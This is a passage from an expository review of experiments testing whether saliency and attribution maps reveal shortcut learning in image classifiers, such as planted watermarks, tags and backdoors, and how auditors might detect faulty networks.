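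*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects to randomizing a network from the output down, because the lower layers that haven't yet been randomized still respond to the image as before. Units with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly, whatever random weights lie above them. Even a faithful method should therefore give somewhat similar maps before and after randomization, while a method that returned new random noise each time would easily pass the test.

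The choice of which layers to shuffle can also affect the test's result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a method that explains how far apart a network places two inputs. Eleven of the twelve correlations with the original map were between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling one particular layer on its own gave a correlation of 0.92.

Anna Hedström and colleagues revised the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version averages maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them. The other measures how much a map's entropy rises when all the weights are randomized, instead of comparing maps. This is the entropy of the histogram of scores, which differs from attribution entropy. A map with equal scores everywhere has the highest possible attribution entropy, but its histogram has only one occupied bin and so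 has zero entropy.

A large rise in entropy is evidence that the attribution method responds to training. It doesn't show that the model avoids shortcuts, because a network that has learned to find watermarks should also produce more structured maps than a random one. The revised test therefore doesn't support the idea that low entropy means a sound model or that high entropy means a faulty one.

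### A feature the model has to use

A stricter test needs a model known to use a particular feature. Adding a watermark to one class does not guarantee this, since a network might still recognise the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed that possibility by randomly labelling photographs of two similar bird species and then altering only those with a positive label. The bird no longer predicted the label, so a network that used only the bird would be right half the time on average. A network with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the alteration.

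They trained 100 networks in this way with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, added noise, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of these, Zhou and colleagues computed the share of attribution that fell on the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{Attr}\%(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ the number of pixels. The region counts in unaltered photographs too, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class. The share should be close to 100% for every network.

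None of the five attribution methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image, where random attribution would place 40%. It did better on some alterations than on others. The methods often registered the presence of a watermark better than its absence, much as Google PAIR's maps rarely highlighted the corner where a watermark was missing. SHAP also gave more attribution to larger watermarks, even though the networks depended on small ones just as much. This is a drawback for an audit, since people can usually spot a large watermark without help.

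These networks relied almost entirely on the planted feature, which should make it as easy as possible to find. Networks that learn real shortcuts usually rely on core features as well.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues tested the more realistic case of partial reliance. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared near the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on 50% of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks from five random starting points on each of five random splits.

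The table gives the classifiers' AUROC, which here is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the label, which shows that they had learned a shortcut. They also used the animals, since they did better than chance on pictures without watermarks.

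Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed attribution maps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation), and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. They measured the watermark's relative importance by dividing the average absolute score of its pixels by the average over the whole picture. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received, on average, twice as much attribution as pixels in the picture as a whole.

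Pictures without a watermark scored close to 1 in that area. The next table gives the relative importance for pictures with a watermark, averaged over cats and dogs. The edge detector in the last row has the same value throughout because it uses no model.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
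| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge detector | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Clark and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure the share of the variation in relative importance that each factor explained. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training, as opposed to being balanced, explained only 2% or 3%. They conclude that attribution depends mostly on how conspicuous a feature is in the test picture and only slightly on what the network learned.

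Clark and colleagues found support for this when they retrained the networks with dark pixels stored as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones. The pictures held the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. However, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. So did Integrated Gradients, except for networks trained without watermarks. These methods depend on a pixel's numerical value as well as on the gradient, so they give a bright watermark less importance when it is stored as low numbers. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave more importance to watermarked areas.

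They found a similar pattern when the shortcut was the brightness of the whole picture. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and in the confounded version they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. For four of the five methods, attribution to lightness rose with the brightness of the test picture in every training condition. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in altered pictures, whether darkened or brightened, but only for the confounded networks. A useful signal would behave this way, but this result comes from one method in one experiment.

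These data do not show that the maps ignore the model. Compared with balanced training, training without watermarks raised the relative importance for every method and explained between 10% and 33% of the variation. The high scores may also be accurate. Networks that had never seen a watermark had a somewhat lower AUROC on watermarked test data than on clean data, which suggests that the unfamiliar object affected their outputs. Using the watermark as a suppressor may also help a network trained on balanced data. All the networks had the same small architecture, and the analysis took absolute values, which discard the signs that Adebayo and colleagues found to be highly sensitive to the weights.

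Clark and colleagues did not report attribution entropy, but a rough calculation suggests it might differ little between the networks. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels. With Integrated Gradients, it received about 22% of the total attribution in the confounded networks, 20% in the balanced ones and 29% in those trained without watermarks. If attribution were spread evenly within the watermark and evenly across the rest of the image, the normalized entropies would be 0.996, 0.997 and 0.990, respectively. A test for low entropy would therefore flag the networks trained without watermarks before those with the shortcut.

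### Could averaging recover the signal?

An $R^2$ of 0.03 describes how well one picture separates the two kinds of network. An auditor judging a whole model can average over many pictures, and a small but consistent difference may then become visible. For two groups of equal size, the gap between their means in units of the standard deviation is

$$d=2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}},$$

which is about 0.35 when $R^2=0.03$.

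The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. If scores were normally distributed and independent across pictures, one picture's score from a confounded network would be higher than one from a balanced network about 60% of the time. With averages over 100 pictures from each network, the confounded network's would be higher more than 99% of the time, provided that all networks trained on the same data had the same long-run average.

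In practice they do not, because the random seed affects what a network learns. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of that average across seeds, in the same units as $d$, and let $n$ be the number of pictures. The AUROC for telling confounded networks from balanced ones is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(\tau^2+1/n)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\tau$ is 0.1, 100 pictures give an AUROC of 0.96. If $\tau$ is 0.35, no number of pictures can raise it above 0.76.

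The published figures do not show which case is closer to the truth, because Clark and colleagues averaged each picture's score over five networks before computing $R^2$. Zhou and colleagues' results on text models are a reason for caution. They trained networks on beer reviews in which only the choice between "a" and "the" in the first half of the review predicted the label. They then measured the share of attention, an internal weighting of words that some researchers read as attribution, that fell on those words. Over 11 training runs, this share averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every network was more than 97% accurate.

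The figure of 0.35 may also be too pessimistic, because it pools pictures with and without watermarks. Among watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply a gap of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations. But to use that larger gap, the auditor has to know about the watermark, both to choose the pictures and to mark the area over which to sum the scores.

The auditor also needs a reference model, and a network trained on clean pictures would be a misleading one. In the experiment, attribution maps gave the watermark more importance in these networks than in the confounded ones (2.38 against 1.85 for Integrated Gradients), so the suspect network would seem to rely on the watermark less than normal. The balanced networks are a better reference, but training one requires putting watermarks on equal shares of both classes, which again requires knowing about them.

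### Does attribution follow growing reliance?

Another way to test a method is to increase a network's reliance on the shortcut step by step and check whether attribution to the shortcut rises. Zhou and colleagues tried this by tracking networks during training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have been relying more on the planted alteration, so its share of attribution should have risen too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

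Two later experiments had better results. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures attribution to concepts that people can name, such as eyeglasses or blond hair. A separate model that matches images with text finds pictures containing the concept and locates it within them. The method then uses a form of occlusion that hides the concept instead of an arbitrary square, and records how much the classifier's predicted probability changes.

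To test it, Tokas and colleagues put a coloured block on a share of the training pictures, using a different colour for each class. They raised the share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained a separate classifier at each step. As the classifiers relied more on the block, their accuracy on pictures without it fell, and so did the average attribution to real concepts. The correlation between reliance on real concepts and attribution to them was 0.85 for photographs of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. For TCAV, an older method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activations, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42.

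The paper's text describes a calculation using accuracy on clean pictures at four levels of the shortcut, but its table caption describes one using the accuracy gap at all eleven. The reported significance levels are consistent with using all eleven. With one classifier per level, the results also don't show how much of the pattern depends on the seed.

This result is promising because Hide and Seek measured a decline in attribution to known concepts, rather than attribution to the block, so an auditor might use the measure without knowing what had replaced those concepts. The auditor would still need a suitable list of concepts, pictures that contain them and a model that can locate them. A low average from a single classifier also means little without a comparison, because it could reflect a shortcut, an incomplete list of concepts or a classifier whose probabilities barely change no matter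 what is hidden. Tokas and colleagues could compare a series of classifiers that differed only in the strength of the shortcut, but an auditor of one finished model has no such series.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the shortcut in the training pictures instead. Their method scores how strongly each training picture influenced a given test prediction by comparing the directions in which the two pictures would push the network's weights. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the training picture's pixels. The resulting map marks the parts of the training picture that contributed to the test prediction.

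Tracing an error back to the training pictures can expose a shortcut that is missing from the test picture. Bacha and George trained a network on pictures of sheep with a red square in the corner and cows without one. When the network mistook a sheep without a square for a cow, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. A new method traced the error to training pictures of sheep and highlighted their red squares.

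The graded test used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. The share of training dogs with a coloured patch varied across 17 levels, from 0% to 100%, and the test set included ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common among the training dogs, the network misclassified more of these ships. The share of the highest-scoring training pixels that lay inside the patch also rose, but the measurement at each level used only five test ships and the ten most harmful training pictures for each ship.

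The method needs the full training set and the correct label of every test picture it explains. Bacha and George also knew where the patch was, and used its location both to make pictures of ships that would trigger the error and to count pixels inside the patch. Their experiment is good evidence that attribution can track a growing shortcut, but it began with labelled test pictures designed to make the network fail.

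## Experiments with planted shortcuts that the examiner does not know about

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew where it was and measured attribution there. An auditor who receives a finished model does not know whether it has learned a shortcut or where that shortcut might be. Researchers can simulate this situation by planting a shortcut without revealing it to the person or program that examines the maps.

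### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

They trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming the breed of a dog. In each task, they added a spurious feature (a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class.

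A network trained on such pictures might still ignore the feature, so they checked each one with a "spurious score". They took pictures without the feature that the network did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the feature $c$, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}=P\bigl(f(x\oplus c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\bigr),$$

where $x\oplus c$ is the picture with the feature added. If pasting the tag onto 100 such X-rays turns 90 of the answers into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Networks above 0.85 counted as faulty. Networks below 0.1 for all three features and every class counted as sound. Like the sensitivity test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, the score needs neither labels nor maps, only a suspect.

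To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. They computed four similarities:

- Known signal: the faulty network's map of a marked picture against an ideal map that highlights only the mark.
- Cause for concern: the faulty network's map of an unmarked picture against a sound network's map of the same picture. A high value means that an auditor who has only unmarked pictures would notice nothing.
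- False alarm: a sound network's map of a marked picture against the faulty network's map of it.
- False alarm against the ideal: a sound network's map of a marked picture against the map that highlights only the mark.

The table gives the results for the tag. SmoothGrad is the average of the plain gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

| Task and method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
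|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hand, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hand, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hand, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
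| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both faulty and sound networks. In the dog task, plain gradient maps were more similar to the tag-only map for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71), so an auditor who saw a bright tag in such a map would have learned very little about the network.

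Clark and colleagues found a similar result with their watermarked pictures of cats and dogs. Besides measuring attribution inside the watermark, they extracted the strongest pattern shared by the maps of all watermarked test pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern under every training condition, even for networks trained without watermarks. A program that searched these maps for recurring structure would have reported the watermark whether or not it was a shortcut.

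Blur was harder to find, even for someone who knew about it. On hand X-rays, the known-signal similarity was between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps barely highlighted the background that the networks depended on.

### What a similarity of 0.37 means

The cause-for-concern column comes closest to the auditor's real situation, because it uses only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods cannot conclusively reveal an unknown shortcut, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with that. On the scale they adopt, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Every value in the column except those for guided backpropagation is in or near the weak range. Taken at face value, this means the faulty networks' maps looked quite unlike the sound ones', which should have worried an auditor.

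Neither reading is justified without knowing how similar the maps of two sound networks are. If their similarity is typically 0.37, the shortcut has had no detectable effect on the maps, whereas if it is 0.80, the effect is large. Adebayo and colleagues could have measured this, since they trained five networks from different random seeds for each condition, but they report only the similarity between the maps of faulty and sound networks, or between a network's map and an ideal one.

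Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, offer a rough substitute. They trained pairs of Inception v3 networks on chest X-rays, changing only the random starting point, and compared the two networks' maps. SmoothGrad maps had an SSIM of 0.18 for collapsed lungs and 0.27 for pneumonia. Of the eight methods, only two exceeded 0.5 for collapsed lungs and only four for pneumonia. Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung agreed at 0.98, so this much disagreement is not inevitable with such pictures.

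The SmoothGrad maps of the faulty and sound networks in the hand and knee tasks (similarity 0.39 and 0.33) were more alike than those of two sound networks in the chest tasks. If the chest figures applied to the hand and knee tasks, the tag would have left no detectable trace. They may well not apply, because the images and networks differ, but they show that even two sound networks can have a similarity below 0.4.

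The amount of smoothing also affects this baseline. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained networks on two non-overlapping halves of a photograph collection and found that the networks' SmoothGrad maps of the same test picture could be considerably more alike than their plain gradients. They also proved an upper bound on how far a map depends on any single training example. The bound shrinks as the added noise grows, but the map then matches the original gradient less closely. In the chest X-ray comparison, however, SmoothGrad was the least repeatable of the eight methods, so an auditor would have to measure the baseline for the particular network and settings.

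SSIM also hardly separates perfect maps from noise. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the similarity measures on artificial maps for pictures of simple shapes. One set of maps highlighted exactly what a faulty or sound network should use, and another was pure noise. The cause-for-concern similarity was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it cannot be used to show that real maps lack information.

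### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study, which does not depend on SSIM. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals.

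Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one kind of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, scores from the concept method TCAV, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
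| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. TCAV tests a list of concepts that somebody has chosen in advance, so the warned participants had a reason to be suspicious and a score for the actual shortcut.

The maps may still have made people more cautious. People who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Adebayo and colleagues report that the two groups' ratings of the faulty model differed significantly. However, they compared each explanation with no explanation, and did not test whether people could tell the two models apart. People who saw influential training pictures gave every model a 3, so some of the caution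 may come from being shown any explanation at all. A median of 3 would not have stopped anyone from deploying the model.

Software, rather than a person, might propose the candidate shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tried automatically segmenting images as a first step towards testing each segment as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and the procedure did not work for stripes or blur.

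### Measuring a suspect against sound networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built the missing baseline into their method. They used 12 reference models, all ResNet-50 networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet with the same settings and different random seeds. For a picture $x$, let $z$ be the suspect network's map and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the reference networks' maps. The anomaly score is

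$$A=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,d(z,z_i)}{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\,d(z_i,z_j)} .$$

The numerator is the suspect's average distance from the references, and the denominator is the references' average distance from one another. If sound networks' maps are typically 0.30 apart and the suspect's map is 0.45 from theirs, the score is 1.5. The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares two images using another network's internal activations and roughly matches human judgements of similarity.

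They averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet pictures and flagged a suspect network if its average was higher than those of all twelve reference networks. This test would flag another sound network by chance about 8% of the time.

The 24 suspect networks had seven kinds of anomaly. Ten had been trained in unusual ways, for example on noisy pictures, which usually lowered their ordinary accuracy. The other 14 had subtler faults. Four had been trained on sets in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the pictures had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. Six had backdoors, three had been trained without one of the thousand classes, and one had been trained on pictures with blurred faces. The table gives the number of networks that each method flagged.

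| Anomaly | Networks | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual training | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the printed numbers, Integrated Gradients gave all four networks higher scores than all twelve references. If the four were no different from the references, this would happen by luck only once in 1,820 times. None of the 50 pictures had a number added to it, and the method used no labels and no list of suspected shortcuts. The result also held under two changes of the network used to compute the distance.

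Other results depended more on the choice of distance network. Guided backpropagation flagged four backdoored models with the first distance network, but one and five with the other two. An auditor would not know in advance which method to trust. A fifth technique, which synthesises a picture to show what a layer responds to, flagged all six backdoored models but only one of the four models with printed numbers. Flagging a model whenever any of the five techniques flags it would raise the false alarm rate to as much as 38%.

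A flag means only that the network is unusual. Integrated Gradients also flagged all six networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture, and many people would consider that robustness an improvement. The auditor would need further evidence to call the anomaly a shortcut.

The detector may have failed on missing classes and blurred faces partly because of the sample. Fifty pictures drawn from a thousand classes contain, on average, 0.05 pictures of any given class, so the detector almost never received the pictures on which these networks behave differently.

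Denain and Steinhardt tested for this by scoring individual pictures. For each faulty network, they mixed 40 normal pictures with 40 on which the network should behave abnormally, such as pictures with a printed number. The table shows how well the anomaly score separates the two groups, measured by AUROC. With so few pictures, they treat values from 0.4 to 0.6 as indistinguishable from guessing.

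| Anomaly | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on 10% of training pictures | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Number on 30% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Number on 50% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Number on 100% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Six backdoors | 0.94–0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Three missing classes | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.40–0.74 |
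| Blurred faces | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

For blurred faces, the maps did differ on the affected pictures, which showed people playing the harmonica. Averaging over random photographs had hidden this difference. The maps mostly failed to reveal the missing classes, even on pictures of those classes.

The value of 0.42 looks odd, since Integrated Gradients had flagged that network as a whole. A likely reason is that every picture in the network's training data had a number on it. Ordinary photographs were as unlike its training data as numbered ones were unlike the reference networks' training data, so its maps could be abnormal on both.

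Denain and Steinhardt regard their tests as easy. The reference models differed only by seed, whereas real networks also differ in architecture and training settings. Half the backdoors contaminated 30% to 50% of the training data. They also point out that an auditor of a large new model may have no suitable normal models to compare it with.

### References chosen to test one suspicion

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can use fewer models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes OSCAR, a method that uses three networks: the one being audited, one trained for the same task on data balanced for a sensitive attribute such as sex, and one that predicts that attribute. OSCAR divides each network's attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all test images.

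The method then removes from the suspect's ranking whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict by linear regression, and does the same for the attribute network. If $e_{\text{suspect}}$ and $e_{\text{attribute}}$ are the remainders, the partial correlation is

$$\rho=\operatorname{Corr}(e_{\text{suspect}},\,e_{\text{attribute}}).$$

A high value means that the suspect departs from the balanced network in the direction of the regions that reveal the attribute.

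In one experiment, the suspect model learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 portraits in which all the blond people were women and all the others men, except for 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. Other suspect models learned to detect Alzheimer's disease or fluid around the lungs from similarly skewed data. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Adding exceptions to the training data lowered the correlation towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for portraits.

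This tracked the shortcut better than a common alternative, which tests whether a simple classifier can predict a person's sex from the suspect network's internal activations. A network can represent sex without relying on it, and for one portrait network that test's AUROC barely changed, from 0.98 with the most skewed data to 0.97 with balanced data.

The permutation tests probably overstate the significance of the results, because they shuffle the regions as if each were an independent observation. At this image size, a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 cells before enlargement, so neighbouring regions contain largely the same information. The steady decline as exceptions are added is better evidence.

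OSCAR needs the attribute labels and two extra networks. An auditor who has those labels and the correct answers for the test pictures can instead measure accuracy for each combination of class and sex, which also exposed the fault in these experiments. The maps also show where the evidence is, which is useful when people cannot see what in an X-ray reveals a patient's sex. A follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), applies the idea to individual pictures and groups those with similar patterns of shortcut and task evidence, so an auditor can inspect the riskiest groups.

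Named objects can serve a similar purpose. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) compares how important segments such as "person", "rock" and "water" are to networks classifying actions that usually take place in one setting. In a network trained on less biased pictures, the person was more important and the surroundings were generally less important. This method also needs a second, less biased network, and somebody has to decide that rock and water are the wrong evidence.

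### A classifier that learns what faulty maps look like

The title of Cardozo and colleagues' paper directly answers Adebayo's with the claim that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. They argue that maps may differ even when a person sees no difference, so they replaced the person with a second classifier that receives a map and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound network.

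If half the maps come from each kind of network, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of maps. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy above 0.5 on new networks shows that the maps contain information about the fault. Accuracy of 0.5 would be weaker evidence that they contain none, because a better classifier might find some.

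The experiments used 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each of three artifacts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The second classifier was trained on Integrated Gradients maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested on maps from the other 30 of each kind. The pictures came from two computer-generated collections: dSprites, which has flat white shapes on black, and 3dshapes, which has solid objects in coloured rooms.

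On dSprites, the classifier was right about 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for noise. These are averages, and accuracy varied widely between pictures. In the table, the "marked class" is the class that carried the artifact during the faulty networks' training.

| Artifact | Marked class, artifact visible | Other classes, artifact visible | Marked class, no artifact | Other classes, no artifact |
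|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Stripe | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Noise | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The classifier did better when the artifact was visible, but it also did well on pictures of the marked class that lacked it. Bacha and George argue that methods restricted to the test picture cannot show the shortcut in such cases. Differences in the rest of the map were enough for the classifier, even with no artifact to highlight.

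Accuracy was lowest on pictures of other classes without the artifact, but it still stayed above 0.5. Artificial maps that highlighted exactly what each network was expected to use gave 0.49 on these pictures, because a faulty and a sound network would both rely on the shape. The real networks evidently differed in ways the artificial maps don't capture, so learning a shortcut for one class seems to affect how a network handles the others.

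On 3dshapes, accuracy was at least 98% for every artifact and every type of picture. The black background of dSprites may explain part of the contrast between the two datasets, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline must give black pixels a score of zero. 3dshapes pictures show a coloured room, so every part of the map can carry information. In the maps of unmarked 3dshapes pictures, Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of which networks were faulty.

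These results show that attribution maps can contain information about a shortcut even when it does not appear in the picture. They do not establish what the classifier was detecting. A network with an easy shortcut may learn the real shapes less thoroughly, and the classifier could have been detecting poorly learned shapes. It might then also flag a network that has no shortcut but was trained too briefly.

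The word "unknown" in the paper's title also needs qualification. The classifier received no description of the square, but it learned from the maps of 70 networks that relied on that square, each marked as faulty. Cardozo and colleagues could mark them because they had planted the artifact. The classifier's training used no labelled test failures, but it used far more information about the fault than the engineer with the knee X-rays had. Denain and Steinhardt's detector needed no faulty examples, only 12 sound networks of the same design, but the engineer had none of those either.

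The examiner could try planting many different artifacts in her training data, training networks on it, and teaching a classifier to recognise those networks. This would help only if a classifier trained on squares and stripes also recognised a network that relied on a hospital tag. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested on the same artifact each time, so their accuracies do not show whether a classifier would work on an artifact it was not trained on.

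## Do the entropy and placement of attributions track accuracy under distribution shift?

Most of the experiments so far classified networks as either faulty or sound. But networks rely on shortcuts to varying degrees, and a developer may need to choose among several with similar test accuracy the one that will perform best on new data. Attribution maps could help if a property such as their entropy, or how much of the score falls on the background, tracked accuracy under distribution shift. Checking this requires many trained networks and labelled test data from a shifted distribution.

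### Learning rate and dispersed maps

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, used attribution entropy as a sign of shortcut learning. They mainly studied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a network's weights. They trained networks at a range of learning rates, usually until they fitted every training example, and tested them on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

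Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy on these data. The table shows the lowest and highest average accuracy of a ResNet-18 across learning rates.

| Training data | Core feature | Spurious feature | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of a digit | Its colour | 68–92% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 85–96% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Small photograph | Digit beside it | 26–48% |
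| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 35–48% |

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the few training examples on which the spurious feature and the label disagree (2.5% in the first two datasets). A network learns the spurious feature first because it is simpler, so it gets these examples wrong. A high learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so its wrong predictions become confident. The loss on these examples then far exceeds the loss on the rest, and the next updates push the network away from the shortcut.

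They also measured entropy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, photograph collections whose spurious features nobody has labelled. They assumed that a network that uses backgrounds, textures or colours would have more dispersed maps than one that uses an object's contours. They used a segmentation network to outline the background in each picture and computed the share of attribution that fell on it. As the learning rate of a ResNet-18 rose, test accuracy improved while entropy and the background share fell.

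The size of these changes is unclear because the graphs rescale each curve to its own range, and the tables that give the original ranges for other measures omit entropy and the background share. The change in entropy could be tiny, like the differences Myana and colleagues found between networks.

A bigger limitation is that the test images in these three datasets come from the same distribution as the training images. On the shifted data in the table, Barsbey and colleagues reported other measures instead of entropy, such as how selectively a network's units respond to each class. They therefore relate the learning rate to entropy on one group of datasets and to accuracy under shift on another, but never compare entropy with that accuracy directly.

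Even a direct comparison would have involved networks that differed only in learning rate. The learning rate also affects how many of a network's units are active, which could change the entropy of its maps whether or not it uses a shortcut. Testing entropy as a detector would require checking whether it still ranks networks correctly when they differ for many reasons. Barsbey and colleagues had suitable networks, because they also varied the batch size, momentum, regularization and loss function, but they did not report entropy for them.

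The premise also holds only for some shortcuts, such as the background in the 16-cell example but not the watermark. It probably fails for MNIST-CIFAR too, where the shortcut is a thin white digit on black and the core feature is a full photograph. Black pixels score zero with a black baseline, so a network that relied on the digit would tend to have more concentrated maps than one that relied on the photograph.

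### Robust training makes maps sparser

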